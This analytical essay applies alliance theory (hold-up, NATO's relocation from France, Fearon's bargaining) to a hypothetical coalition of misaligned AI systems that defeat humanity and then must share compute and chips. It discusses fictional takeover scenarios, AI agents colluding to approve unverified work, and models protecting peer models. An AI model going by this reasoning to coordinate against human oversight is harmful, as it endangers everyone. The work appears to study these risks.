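Duffield answers that institutions, once they exist, may develop independently of governments' reasons for creating them. That is possible, and NATO's use of its existing headquarters in Bosnia is consistent with it. But this answer restates the institutionalist claim without testing it.

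Researchers could compare alliances that have the same dominant member. The United States and South Korea have had a combined command since 1978, while the United States and Japan have kept their forces under separate commands. Both alliances outlasted the Soviet Union, so a combined command was not essential to survival. But North Korea and then China gave both other reasons to continue.

Government records could provide stronger evidence. The most useful case would be a cabinet that no longer wanted an alliance, asked what leaving would involve, and stayed because of the answer. If the records showed ministers worrying about the price of new radars or the years needed to train a staff, the assets would have affected the decision. Waltz's explanation would be better if the ministers worried only about offending Washington.

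Allies who lost an asset by accident would also be a useful test, because the loss would not reflect how much they valued each other. The United States and the Philippines come close. In June 1991 the eruption of Mount Pinatubo buried Clark Air Base, one of the largest American bases abroad, in ash, and the United States decided not to repair it. In September the Philippine Senate rejected a new agreement on the naval base at Subic Bay, and the Americans left the following year.

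The 1951 defence treaty stayed in force after the American bases closed. Cooperation shrank during the 1990s, then grew again as China pressed its claims in the South China Sea, and in 2014 the two governments agreed to let American forces use Philippine bases. This suggests that the bases helped keep the alliance active but that the treaty could survive without them. The effect of losing the bases is hard to isolate, because the Soviet threat was disappearing in the same months and the Senate's vote had nothing to do with the volcano.

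## When shared assets bind allies and when they give one ally leverage

An asset that allies share gives them a reason to stay together, but it may also let one of them demand better terms from the other. Economists call this hold-up, and they first explained it by studying firms. At Subic Bay, for example, the United States had spent heavily on docks it could not take away, and the Philippine Senate could close the naval base because it stood on Philippine soil.

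### How hold-up works

In *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) use a printing press to illustrate the problem. Its owner installs it for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. That just covers the owner's costs, which are $1,500 a day to run the press and $4,000 a day to pay for it. Another publisher nearby would pay at most $3,500 a day.

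Once the press is installed, the first publisher can claim to be short of money and offer only $3,600. The owner would then lose $1,900 a day on the investment, but would lose more by switching to the other publisher. The first publisher can therefore take almost $2,000 a day from the owner. If there were no other publisher, the owner's only alternative would be to move the press elsewhere, and $3,000 a day would be at risk.

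The press owner can also take advantage of the publisher. A newspaper cannot miss an edition and may have no other press at hand, so the owner can invent a breakdown and ask for more money. A contract gives the publisher limited protection because a lawsuit takes much longer than a day. Klein and colleagues suggest that this is why newspapers usually own their presses, while book publishers usually don't because a book can wait and a printer anywhere in the country can produce it.

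People who fear hold-up take precautions. The publisher may pay for a standby press that would otherwise waste money, or avoid specialised arrangements even when they are cheaper.

The problem can be worse for allies because no court enforces their bargains. Suppose a small ally and a large one share an intelligence network, and a break would lose the small ally 10 a year and the large one 2. Staying together avoids a combined loss of 12. If they split that gain equally, each ends up 6 better off than after a break. To get there, the small ally gives the large one 4 a year, perhaps through trade concessions. The small ally is then down 4 instead of 10, and the large one is up 4 instead of down 2.

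| Case | Small ally's loss from a break | Large ally's loss from a break | Small ally pays | Combined loss from a break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal dependence | 10 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Small ally builds a backup | 4 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Equal dependence | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |

The backup saves the small ally 3 a year in concessions, so it is worth building for anything less than that, even if nobody ever uses it. But it also halves the allies' combined loss from parting. Equal dependence removes the leverage and increases the loss from a break, but the large ally would have to give up its 4 a year to accept it.

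The equal split is only an assumption. The actual split depends largely on whether the small ally believes the large ally's threat. A threat to cut off intelligence for a week may be more believable than a threat to leave the alliance, because the large ally would lose little by carrying it out.

### Mutual hostages

Specialised investments can also reassure a partner. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, observes that believable promises and threats both appear mainly where someone has made an irreversible, specialised investment.

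A buyer could reassure a supplier by handing over a deposit, but the supplier might then find a pretext to keep it. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, considers a safer arrangement in which each partner invests in equipment to serve the other. Each keeps its own equipment, so neither holds the other's property, but both lose if the relationship ends.

His model shows how this can keep partners together through a bad year. Suppose a part costs 1 to make, sells for an agreed price of 2 and is normally worth 4 to the buyer. In a slow year it is worth only 1.9. A firm that only buys will cancel its order to avoid losing 0.1, although the part is worth 0.9 more than it costs to make.

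If two such firms supply each other, and cancelling one order ends both, each firm loses 0.1 on what it buys but makes 1 on what it sells, so both keep trading. If the parts became worthless to both, each would lose 2 on its purchase and make only 1 on its sale, so they would stop. Mutual dependence can therefore preserve a relationship when its benefits shrink, but not when they disappear.

Williamson stresses that the argument works only if both partners have specialised assets at risk. Even then, a government may break the tie and accept the loss if it wants something else more. Wallander gives the gas pipeline between the Soviet Union and Western Europe as an example of mutual dependence, since the seller needed the buyers as much as they needed the gas. The trade survived the end of the Cold War and the Soviet collapse. But after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it cut most of its deliveries,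 at heavy cost to both sides. Its share of the European Union's pipeline gas imports fell from over 40 per cent in 2021 to about 8 per cent in 2023.

### Specialisation and control

The political scientist David Lake applied this reasoning to states in his 1999 book *Entangling Relations*, from which Wallander took the example of the Pacific naval bases. Allies save money by specialising. If one keeps a large navy and the other a large army, neither has to pay for both. But each then has more to lose if its partner abandons it, drags it into an unwanted war or demands more in return for its help.

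A state can reduce these dangers by controlling its partner. Lake describes a range of relationships, from an alliance, in which each state makes its own decisions, through protectorates to empire. Control takes resources, because the dominant state may have to station troops, pay subsidies or suppress resistance. Lake therefore expects states to seek more control when a partner's betrayal would be very damaging and control takes relatively few resources.

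Suppose specialising saves a state 5 a year, but being abandoned would cost it 40. If the chance of abandonment is 15 per cent a year, the expected annual loss is 6, which is more than specialising saves. If the state can reduce that chance to 5 per cent by spending 2 a year on control, the expected loss falls to 2 and specialising brings a net gain of 1.

After 1945, the United States needed a host government's consent for some of its Pacific bases but not others. It governed the islands of Micronesia as a trust territory from 1947, so no host government there could close its bases. In the Philippines, which became independent in 1946, it needed the government's consent to keep them.

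A state that controls its partner protects itself at the partner's expense, as the Soviet Union's allies found in the Warsaw Pact. A weaker state may accept such control more willingly if it gets something in return, as West Germany did when it joined NATO.

### What one partner can keep

The leverage an asset gives also depends on whether one partner could take it and use it alone. If the five farms fall out, the farmer whose shed holds the harvester can lock the door, and the mechanic can leave and use the same skills elsewhere.

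Frieden (1994), in *International investment and colonial control*, uses this difference to explain why colonial powers ruled some places directly and not others. A mine or plantation keeps producing income for whoever seizes it, so investors in mines had more reason to want their own government to rule the territory. A car company's branch factory is worth much less to a government that seizes it, because the factory depends on the parent company's designs, parts and managers, and the parent might also be its best customer.

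Frieden's argument fits the pattern of later seizures. In the developing countries that seized foreign firms most selectively, 59 per cent of seizures were in mining, oil and similar industries. The evidence isn't decisive, because poorer countries tended to attract more investment in raw materials and may have differed in other ways. How easily a government can take an asset may also change. Governments left most foreign oil companies alone between 1956 and 1972, then nationalised most of their holdings in developing countries within about three years.

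If an alliance breaks up, its members are likely to compete for its bases, pipelines and ammunition dumps, and members of an AI coalition might compete for its data centres. A headquarters is harder to capture because its value lies mostly in people who know how to work together.

### France leaves the command, 1966

In 1966 France forced its allies to find out how much of NATO they could move. President Charles de Gaulle announced that French forces would leave the integrated command and that allied troops and headquarters would have to leave France by 1 April 1967. According to CVCE's *Political consultations on defence matters after France's withdrawal*, British officials had been studying the possibility since 1963 but were surprised by how little time they had.

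The Senate Finance Committee's *Settlement for "FRELOC" Debt* (1975), the record of a hearing on what France owed for the American move out of France, shows how large the move was. The United States had 32,000 soldiers and civilian employees at 186 installations in France, with 38,000 dependants and about 820,000 tons of supplies. It moved more than 380,000 tons of the supplies to West Germany and 145,000 to Britain, sent some home and disposed of another 170,000. A Defense Department official said the job was essentially finished within a year, although the last allied forces and equipment did not leave until the spring of 1968.

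The people and files moved fastest. *March*, U.S. European Command's short history of the operation, describes how the American headquarters for Europe closed near Paris on 14 March 1967 and resumed full activity in Stuttgart the next day, with about 740 staff already there. Most of the files that left Paris one afternoon were ready for use in Stuttgart the next afternoon. The command was lucky to find a barracks that another American headquarters had just vacated, but it still had a $62 million budget for the new site.

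NATO's military headquarters, SHAPE, moved to Mons in Belgium. France had offered to let the North Atlantic Council stay in Paris, but Britain persuaded the other allies to move it too, and it went to Brussels.

The United States spent $102 million on moving and $163 million on new facilities. The buildings and other works it gave up had originally cost $467 million. Replacement was cheaper partly because the United States used the move to cut 18,000 military posts in Europe and did not replace everything. An estimate based on its existing assets would have overstated the cost of leaving.

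The two governments then disagreed about what the abandoned installations were worth. In January 1969 the United States claimed $378 million, of which $276 million was for the use it had lost and the rest was for moving costs. It assumed that each installation had a useful life of twenty years and charged France for the years remaining after 1966. France thought it should pay only what the installations were worth to France, and in 1972 it offered about $43 million. They settled on $100 million in December 1974. A State Department official told the senators that without a political settlement the United States would have recovered nothing.

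The gap between these figures resembles the one between the publishers' offers in the printing-press example. An air base was worth more to the Americans, who had a network of bases and the aircraft to use them, than to a host that already had bases of its own. By 1975, only two of nine former American air bases were working French air force bases. The French army had taken over several others but closed most of their runways, and one base was unused. France kept the land and concrete, but much of their value had come from an organisation that had left.

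France remained a member of the alliance and cooperated with it through several arrangements that, according to CVCE, survived or replaced the old ones. About 60,000 French troops stayed in West Germany under a new agreement between the two countries. In August 1967 the French chief of staff and NATO's supreme commander agreed that these troops could come under an allied commander in wartime if the French president consented. France also stayed in NATO's air-defence warning network, gave allied aircraft yearly permission to fly over its territory, and kept open a military oil pipeline from the Atlantic coast to the German border region. The Americans were still using the pipeline in 1975, so they left its cost out of their claim.

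A state can leave a shared asset without leaving the alliance, as France did when it left NATO's integrated military command. The risk to France was fairly low because it had its own nuclear weapons and West Germany lay between it and the Soviet army. Its allies would have had to fight in front of France whether or not French officers sat in their headquarters. West Germany would have taken a greater risk by leaving the command.

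The case also shows the limits of a host's leverage. France had been proposing reforms of the alliance since 1950, and its foreign minister thought further negotiation would fail because the other allies preferred the existing arrangements. French territory was useful to them, but they found it easier to move out than to give de Gaulle the alliance he wanted. France rejoined the integrated command in 2009.

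### Europe's dependence on the United States in 2025 and 2026

The European allies are now in a weaker position than the Americans were in 1966, because the United States owns much of what they depend on. That includes the coordinating functions IISS highlighted, such as satellite intelligence, long-range transport aircraft and the command posts that direct large operations. Many European air forces also fly the American F-35 fighter, which needs American spare parts and software updates.

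Lacking some of these services would hurt sooner than lacking others. A government can order tanks from another country and wait, much as a book publisher can find another printer. A missile warning is useless if it arrives late, so it is more like the newspaper's press.

For decades both the United States and its allies saw advantages in the arrangement. Wolford's *American Alliances and the Long Peace* describes allies passing much of their defence burden to the United States, which gained influence over their foreign policies in return. Under American protection, Germany and Japan also had little need to rearm on a scale that would frighten their neighbours.

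The clearest recent use of such dependence as leverage was against Ukraine, which is not a NATO member. In March 2025, after a public quarrel between the American and Ukrainian presidents, the United States suspended military aid and intelligence sharing. It restored both about a week later, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a ceasefire. European governments could see that the United States might suspend support to them just as quickly.

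Dependence also seems to have affected trade. In July 2025 the European Union accepted a 15 per cent American tariff on most of its exports. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said the deal was also about security and Ukraine. His statement is direct evidence that the negotiators considered American military protection, although the EU also had economic reasons to fear a trade war.

But dependence did not make Europeans give way on everything. In January 2026 President Donald Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his demand for Greenland, a self-governing part of Denmark. Denmark refused to give up the island, and Trump withdrew the threat within days.

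It is harder to tell whether dependence has preserved the alliance. At a summit in The Hague in June 2025, NATO's members agreed to raise spending on defence and related needs to 5 per cent of national income by 2035. Many European governments hoped this would keep the United States committed, so the pledge looks like the small ally's payment in the table. But they also had to prepare for a more dangerous Russia, and would probably have raised spending even if they had trusted Washington completely.

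Europeans have also begun to duplicate what the Americans provide. In May 2025 the European Union created a €150 billion loan programme for weapons, which generally requires at least 65 per cent of the cost of components to come from Europe, including Ukraine. Denmark has been selective about replacing American equipment. In September 2025 it chose a Franco-Italian air-defence system over the American Patriot, but a month later it announced that it would buy 16 more American F-35s. A country that already has the pilots, hangars and spare parts for one type of aircraft would find it expensive to add a second type.

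NATO has also redistributed some of its command posts. In February 2026 it announced that Britain would take over from American officers at the joint headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, that Italy would do the same in Naples, and that Germany and Poland would take turns running the headquarters at Brunssum in the Netherlands. The United States would lead the alliance's air, land and naval commands and keep the post of supreme commander. European officers will gain experience of running large operations, but they will still need American satellites and aircraft to carry them out.

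Building substitutes for those would take much longer. The IISS estimate of about $1 trillion to replace key American forces includes 25 years of ownership costs as well as the purchase price. Researchers at Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, and the Kiel Institute estimated in February 2025 that Europe would need the equivalent of 300,000 more troops and about €250 billion a year in extra spending. The following month, the *Financial Times* reported that several European governments were discussing a plan to take over most American responsibilities in five to ten years. Until the substitutes are ready, Europeans will pay for them while remaining exposed to American pressure, and Washington will have some reason to use its leverage before that leverage shrinks.

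## The case that shared compute, infrastructure and code would hold an AI coalition together

European governments find it hard to do without American satellites and software because they have planned their defences around them for decades. AI systems that had joined forces against humanity might come to depend on one another in a similar way. No published work appears to have applied the theory of alliance institutions to such a coalition, and research on alliances and research on AI have had little contact, so the steps connecting them here are inference.

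Some work addresses closely related questions. *The Coalition*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the history of alliances to argue that the United States and China should unite against a dangerous AI. It distinguishes such a coalition, which aims to defeat a threat, from a defence pact like NATO, which aims to deter one. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) uses game theory to study which groupings of AI agents are stable. In its formula, stability falls with the square root of the number of agents, so a group four times as large is about half as stable. It covers how the agents behave but not anything they own together. Two works of fiction say more about shared ownership.

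### Two fictional coalitions

The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario and the earlier *AI 2027* (2025) test reasoning about AI by turning it into a detailed story. They can show that a sequence of events is coherent, but they are not evidence that it would happen.

In the 2026 scenario, a misaligned American system called Agent-4 and a misaligned Chinese one called Deep-1 agree to work together. To guard against betrayal, they form something like a "corporate merger", in which hundreds of thousands of copies of both systems work together throughout the research pipeline of Deep-1's developer. The merged systems are far more capable than Deep-1 was alone, and Agent-4 shares many better algorithms. Deep-1 improves so much that its developer renames it Deep-2.

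Two months later the pair reach their treaty with Elara-3, the AI loyal to the United States. The treaty gives Deep-2 half of outer space and the other two systems a quarter each. To enforce it, the three systems design a new one, Consensus-1, and have factories make chips that can run nothing else. Making enough of these chips takes nearly a year, because Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips. In the meantime governments shut down about 90 per cent of AI compute and cut the fast cables between the remaining chips, so that nobody can train a stronger system.

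*AI 2027* includes an AI system called Consensus-1 in both of its endings. In the ending where people lose control, the American and Chinese systems agree to build it as a successor that combines their goals. They design its hardware together, and it replaces them both. In 2030 it kills almost everyone and then spreads through the solar system. In the other ending, a misaligned Chinese system bargains with an American one that serves people, and the first duty of Consensus-1 is to enforce their treaty.

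Like the 2026 scenario, *AI 2027* never shows separate partners coexisting after they defeat humanity. In one ending people survive, and in the other a single successor has already replaced the partners.

### What an AI coalition might share

The table lists the assets an AI coalition would most likely share, sorted by Wallander's categories and by how easily one partner could take them. The classifications are inferences, since nobody has built such a coalition.

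| Asset | General or specific | Could one partner copy or seize it? | Use after victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | General | Seize, but not copy quickly | Running the partners' systems for any purpose |
| Chip factories and power | General | Seize, though a factory needs suppliers | Making more compute and more industry |
| Common code and protocols | Mostly general, partly specific to the partners | Copy, at almost no cost | Coordinating work, together or apart |
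| Mixed teams of agents | General in their tasks, specific to the partners | Each keeps its own agents and loses the other's | Research, planning and construction |
| Mutual monitoring | Specific to mistrust | No, because it needs the other's consent | Warning each partner if the other is arming |
| Hardware tied to the joint system | Specific to the partners' agreement | Seize, but the taker could not run its own systems on it | Enforcing the division of the gains |

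Code is the weakest tie in the table, because both partners can leave with all of it. But *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that when AI agents build a convention into shared infrastructure, such as the list of tools that every agent uses, newcomers take it as normal and it can persist without the agents that started it. A convention can also survive a separation, however, as when rival companies use the same internet standards.

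### General assets and expansion

NATO's flexible response strategy was of little use once the Soviet army had withdrawn from Eastern Europe. An AI coalition's main assets would probably keep their value much better, because almost any ambitious goal needs computers, electricity and factories. In *AI 2027*, AI systems convert car plants to make robots, then use most of the new capacity to expand further. By the end of 2028 they produce a million robots a month. The industry that helped them win could then build mines, solar panels and rockets.

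The members of an AI coalition would still have a use for their shared compute, infrastructure and code after a victory, which is the condition on which Keohane's argument most often fails. But assets can be useful to both partners without being more useful shared than divided. Two AI systems with ten data centres could take five each, whereas NATO's allies could not have divided its command. The assets would hold the partners together only if each controlled something that the other needed and could not soon replace, for example if one ran the chip factories and the other made the machines inside them.

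Victory might increase that dependence for a time. *AI 2027* supposes that a young robot economy would rely heavily on goods from the human economy. Partners who defeated humanity at that stage would lose those suppliers and have only each other to rely on. If they waited until their industry could make everything it needed, each might have its own complete supply chain. The system that destroys humanity in *AI 2027* waits until robots have filled their special zones and large parts of the ocean. So shared industry would probably bind partners most tightly after an early victory, which a cautious coalition would avoid.

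Growth adds to the case for staying. Suppose the joint industry has a size of 1 and doubles every twelve months, but would double only every fifteen months if the partners split it equally and had to duplicate each other's work. After five years together, the industry grows to 32 and each partner's half is worth 16. If they split at the start, each partner's share grows from 0.5 to only 8, half as much.

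The separated partners would still reach 16, only fifteen months later. That delay would matter to a government with an election coming but might not matter to an AI system that plans to spread across galaxies. *AI 2027* describes a system with this attitude, since starting to colonise space a few years late would reduce what it could ever reach by only a tiny fraction. As in the earlier formula, replacement costs matter less to members who look far ahead. The same patience would make a war over the data centres look foolish, since a system that lost the war would lose everything. Patient partners might therefore have a good reason not to fight but only a weak reason to keep sharing.

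### Monitoring and mistrust

Wallander's theory gives more support to the claim that assets for managing mistrust would hold the coalition together. Arrangements for monitoring each other would become more useful once the partners were each other's main rivals.

There are proposals for something similar between states. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes AI chips in a tamper-proof enclosure, with a second processor that can verify how the chip is used or enforce rules about its use. Its companion, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), explains how rival countries could trust such chips. Each bloc would keep a representative in the factories. The manufacturing machines could be locked to one approved design, so that making anything else would require a joint official's permission. Someone other than the manufacturer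 would test the chips, and inspectors would examine perhaps one finished chip in a thousand in detail.

At that rate, a country that slipped 100 altered chips into the supply would have about a 10 per cent chance of being caught. The chance rises to 63 per cent with 1,000 chips and to over 99 per cent with 5,000. A small fraud would often succeed, but a large secret build-up would very likely be discovered.

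AI partners might monitor each other faster and more thoroughly than governments do, although it is doubtful whether one very capable system could verify what another was doing. Even if it could, monitoring would not require a coalition. Under a 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites while their countries were still adversaries. Two AI systems could likewise divide everything they owned, stop working together and keep inspecting each other. Monitoring is therefore a better reason to expect peace between former partners than to expect the partnership to continue.

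### Interleaved systems

If both partners' agents work in every part of a joint operation, neither can leave quickly. To run the data centres alone, a system would first have to replace its partner's agents in security, maintenance, chip design and everything else. The partner would see this happening and could respond. France gave its allies a year to leave its territory, and they needed most of that time.

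The merger in the 2026 scenario is the clearest example of such interleaving, but it ends within weeks. Deep-1's human developer worries about sabotage and finds that its own system is now nearly as capable as Agent-4, so it freezes every running copy of Agent-4. Although Deep-1 did not choose the freeze, it shows how fast whoever controls the machines can end such a merger. Agent-4 had contributed mostly knowledge, which it could not take back, and its partner's side could withdraw the computers it had contributed at any time. The publisher in the printing-press example had the same advantage once the press was in place.

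Yet Agent-4 and Deep-2 go on cooperating. In its commentary, the AI Futures Project attributes this to "continued interdependence", explaining that neither system could seize power alone. By then they no longer share a pipeline, but they still face a stronger opponent in the United States, which has most of the world's compute and a rival AI that is improving quickly. On this point the scenario fits the realist view of alliances better than the institutionalist one, and such a tie would end once the opponent was gone.

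Partners could make their interdependence more durable by building it into the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that chips could block certain computations without an unexpired licence. It also suggests encrypting a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, so that only particular chips could read them. Anyone from a chip's owner to a quorum of states could set the rules. By extension, two AI partners could require both of their signatures to renew every licence. If one seized the other's data centres, the chips would stop when the licences ran out.

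That would be a mutual hostage in Williamson's sense, and it might keep the partners together through a quarrel. It would also let either partner threaten not to sign. A partner with a reserve of unrestricted chips could hold out longer than the other and demand a larger share. The licences would bind both sides equally only if they covered nearly all the compute on each side.

### Whether an AI coalition would have a bureaucracy

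An alliance's staff may defend the institution they work for. Whether a joint body of AI agents would do the same depends on the agents' goals. If the agents are copies of the two partners, each presumably has the goals of the partner it was copied from. It would be more like an officer on loan to NATO than a permanent official, and would support the joint body only as long as that partner did.

Mixed teams might develop loyalties of their own over time. *AI 2027* supposes that its agents think about 200 times as fast as people, so they get a century of experience in six months, enough for institutions and ideologies within the collective to rise and fall. A joint staff could develop strong customs before its makers had finished dividing the gains, and could lose them just as quickly. At that speed, the agents would experience 13.4 years, which Duffield found to be the average life of a defensive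 alliance, in less than four weeks, but building a chip factory would still take them about as long as it takes any other well-run builder.

Recent experiments offer some evidence that cooperation between AI agents can outlast its original purpose. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) had pairs of agents check each other's work under a rule they could not satisfy, and rewarded them for approving the work anyway. Once each pair was routinely approving, Cahyono stopped the reward and told the agents so. Across three models, pairs still approved each other's unverified work in 56, 97 and 100 per cent of later rounds. Pairs that had never received the reward never approved unverified work.

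The habit persisted because of the agents' memories. It disappeared in every case when Cahyono erased both agents' memories, but it often survived when only part of them was erased. It also disappeared almost completely when Cahyono made the rule possible to follow, because the agents then went back to checking properly.

These results modestly support the institutionalists, since the behaviour survived the loss of its reward. They are weaker evidence of loyalty, because an agent given a new partner usually approved that partner's work too, which suggests that it had learned to accept thin evidence and had no special attachment to its old partner. It is also unclear which part of the experiment resembles the defeat of humanity. Cooperation might continue out of habit if victory is like the end of the reward, but it would stop at once if victory is like the repair of the rule, which removed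 the original cause. Systems dividing up the world would also have much more reason to reconsider their habits than agents checking short pieces of code.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that leading models sometimes acted to protect another model without being told to, and did so more strongly when that model had been cooperative. Such ties might make members of a mixed team reluctant to shut out their colleagues, but concern for a colleague is different from a stake in the organisation.

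An AI system in the coalition could also wipe or retrain its own agents whenever they became too attached to the joint body, a power NATO's members lack over its officials. Or it could prevent such attachment by building agents that keep no memories on which to base loyalty. A commenter on *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* points out that many software services keep no record of a request once they have answered it. An AI bureaucracy with interests of its own therefore seems unlikely to arise by accident and survive, unless its makers failed to notice it or found its memory too useful to erase.

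The members of an AI coalition might deliberately create a permanent official whose only interest is the treaty. Consensus-1 is in effect such an official, and it also controls the hardware.

### Assets or agreement

*AI 2027* explains how such an enforcer could take over without either side trusting the other. Both sides replace their chips at the same pace, so they finish at about the same time. If one attacks when the work is 30 per cent complete, it has to fight the replaced 30 per cent of its own infrastructure as well as everything on the other side. The table shows this for two sides that begin with 100 units of infrastructure each.

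| Share of chips converted on both sides | Units the attacker still controls | Units against it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| 30 per cent | 70 | 130 |
| 60 per cent | 40 | 160 |
| 90 per cent | 10 | 190 |

If the sides are roughly equal in strength, each batch of chips makes an attack less promising. The sides also do not have to find every hidden data centre, because each side's converted infrastructure would help in the search.

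The proposals for real chips are less ambitious. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* says the system would not stop a country with its own chip industry from starting to make unrestricted chips, so governments would have to keep renegotiating which chips the rules covered. Consensus-1 avoids this problem because it can use force. But it depends on giving a very capable system a fixed goal and being sure that the goal has taken hold, which *AI 2027* says is impossible today. In the 2026 scenario, even the systems that design Consensus-1 are not entirely confident that they have succeeded. The essay on mutually misaligned AGIs warns that each maker might also sabotage the new system in its own favour, though it expects that capable systems could manage this risk and perhaps use cryptography to approve the result.

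In the 2026 scenario, the agreement to divide space matters more than Consensus-1, the shared system that enforces it. Without the special chips that run Consensus-1, either side could break the agreement, but the chips would be an expensive network with nothing to enforce if there were no agreement. Shared hardware can explain why a bargain lasts, but the partners have to want the bargain first. In the scenario, they want it because each side could still do the other terrible harm.

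Consensus-1 would also bind its makers differently from the institutions in Keohane's and Wallander's theories. Those institutions last only while their members want to keep them, whereas Consensus-1 would hold its makers to the deal even after they stopped wanting it. The AI Futures Project compares it to a government that people accept so that their neighbours cannot steal from them. Such an arrangement might last a very long time, but its makers could no longer choose whether to stay, and that choice is what alliance theory tries to explain.

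Ordinary shared assets could still matter while the partners were building the enforcer. In the 2026 scenario, building it takes nearly a year, during which governments rely on inspections, surveillance and a shutdown of most of the world's compute. Partners who had already defeated humanity would have no governments to do this for them, so they would have to rely on whatever they had built for the war, such as mutual monitoring, mixed teams and supply chains that neither could run alone. Those ties would only need to make betrayal slow and obvious until enough of the new chips were running, which is a much easier test than the one NATO has passed.

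Whether the partners need such a bridge depends on when they start. In the ending of *AI 2027* where humanity is destroyed, they have Consensus-1 in place before it turns on people, so they never spend a year as the only two powers left with only their old arrangements to hold them together.

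## The case that an AI coalition would split despite its shared assets

If two AI partners defeated humanity with no enforcer already in place, only their ordinary shared assets would hold them together. Breaking those ties would be a one-time loss for each, but whichever defeated the other would gain permanent control of everything.

### What a betrayal would have to cost

Suppose two AI systems have defeated humanity and one of them is considering an attack on the other. Let V be the value of everything the two control and expect to build, and s the share this system will get if peace lasts. If it attacks, it wins with probability p, and the fighting destroys a fraction d of V. It also loses L, the value of working with its partner on the assets they share. It does better by attacking if

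p(1 − d)V − L > sV

Suppose an AI system holds half of the total value, V, and has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of V and leave the rest to the winner. If attacking would also lose the system shared assets worth L to it, attacking is worth 0.63V − L and peace is worth 0.5V. The shared assets deter the attack only if L is at least 13 per cent of V.

The size of L needed to prevent a split depends on how far ahead the system looks. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, V, the present value of a steady output for ever, is 100 years of output, so L has to be worth 13 years of output. At 20 per cent, V is only 5 years of output, and L has to be worth only about eight months. In the earlier example of a joint industry, splitting up delayed each partner's growth by fifteen months. A loss of that size would deter a system with the 20 per cent rate but not one with the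 1 per cent rate.

| Chance of winning | Share destroyed | L needed to deter | If V is 100 years of output | If V is 5 years of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 10 per cent | None | None | None |
| 60 per cent | 10 per cent | 4 per cent of V | 4 years | About 2 months |
| 70 per cent | 10 per cent | 13 per cent of V | 13 years | About 8 months |
| 70 per cent | 30 per cent | None | None | None |
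| 90 per cent | 10 per cent | 31 per cent of V | 31 years | About 19 months |

Evenly matched AI systems don't need shared assets to keep the peace here, because each would have only an even chance of winning something that the war would damage. Shared assets are also unnecessary when war would be very destructive. They matter most when one side has a moderate advantage.

The formula subtracts L whether the attacker wins or loses, although L would not affect an attacker that had been destroyed. If the formula subtracted L only when the attacker wins, the 13 per cent would rise to about 19 per cent.

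The formula also assumes that owning twice as much is worth twice as much, but a more cautious system might not risk an attack. If value grew only with the square root of what a system owned, half of everything would be worth 0.71 and attacking would be worth at most 0.66, so the system would not attack even with no shared assets. Nobody knows whether advanced AI systems would be this cautious.

### New terms instead of war

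Even a system that would gain from an attack might gain more from threatening one. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states ever fight, since war destroys things they could have divided. In his example, two sides bargain over $100. Either can start a war that costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each side, and both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

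More generally, if the first side wins with probability p, and the two sides lose fractions c₁ and c₂ of the prize by fighting, both prefer to war any deal that gives the first side between p − c₁ and p + c₂ of the prize. For the two AI systems, war is worth 0.63 of V to the stronger and 0.27 to the weaker, before counting L, so both do better than war if the stronger gets between 0.63 and 0.73. The stronger now gets half, which is below that range, so it has reason to demand more and its partner has reason to agree.

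Shared assets widen the range of deals that avoid war. If each system would also lose 5 per cent of V in a break, the stronger one would accept as little as 0.58, and the weaker one would concede as much as 0.78. The worst deal for the weaker system would then leave it with 22 per cent instead of 27. This is hold-up again, because the weaker system also has more to lose from a break. The original equal split falls within the range only when L reaches 13 per cent.

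Fearon doubts that wars often start because the disputed prize can't be divided. Governments can link one dispute to another or pay each other, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. If only one side can have something, they can take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did to allocate construction contracts. The things an AI coalition might divide, such as computers, energy and outer space, look easier to share than a throne. If this reasoning is right, a coalition whose members grew unequal would be more likely to change its terms than to go to war.

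### Why a bargain might fail

Some people who write about AI risk expect something closer to a free-for-all. They think AI systems with incompatible goals would each want the whole world for their own purposes, and would know that the others do too. The systems might cooperate for a while against people, but each would rather attack first than be attacked. Fighting could start even before humanity is beaten, because developers keep releasing new systems, and a system that is falling behind may prefer a poor chance of winning now to a worse one later.

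Whether equal partners would behave like this depends on how much it helps to strike first. Suppose whichever system attacks first has a 70 per cent chance of winning. Each can then expect 63 per cent of V from attacking. No division gives both that much, so new terms cannot remove the incentive to attack. Shared assets can remove it if each system would lose 13 per cent of V by breaking the coalition, because an equal split is then as good as an attack. Defences that make a surprise attack less useful would also help.

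A shift in power can also make a bargain fail. Fearon explains preventive war as a commitment problem, in which a side growing stronger cannot bind itself to honour today's terms later. Suppose the two systems are equal now, but in a year one will have a 90 per cent chance of winning a war. The weaker one will then have to accept as little as 9 per cent of V. Even if it receives the entire output of the coming year, worth about 1 per cent of V to a patient system, it ends up with about 10 per cent, whereas attacking today is worth 45 per cent.

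If one AI system in a coalition is gaining power relative to its partner, it would promise the partner a permanent equal split, because both would prefer that to a war now. But the partner has no reason to believe the promise. Shared assets offer limited help, because they give the declining system more to lose by attacking now but also more to lose by refusing bad terms later. AI systems that improve quickly could face this problem much more often than states, whose relative power usually changes over decades.

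Disagreement about who would win is a further obstacle to a deal. If the stronger system puts its chances at 70 per cent but its partner thinks they are even, the stronger will insist on 63 per cent of V and its partner on 45, which adds up to 108 per cent. If breaking up would also cost each of them 5 per cent of V, their demands would fall to 58 and 40 per cent, which just leaves room for a deal.

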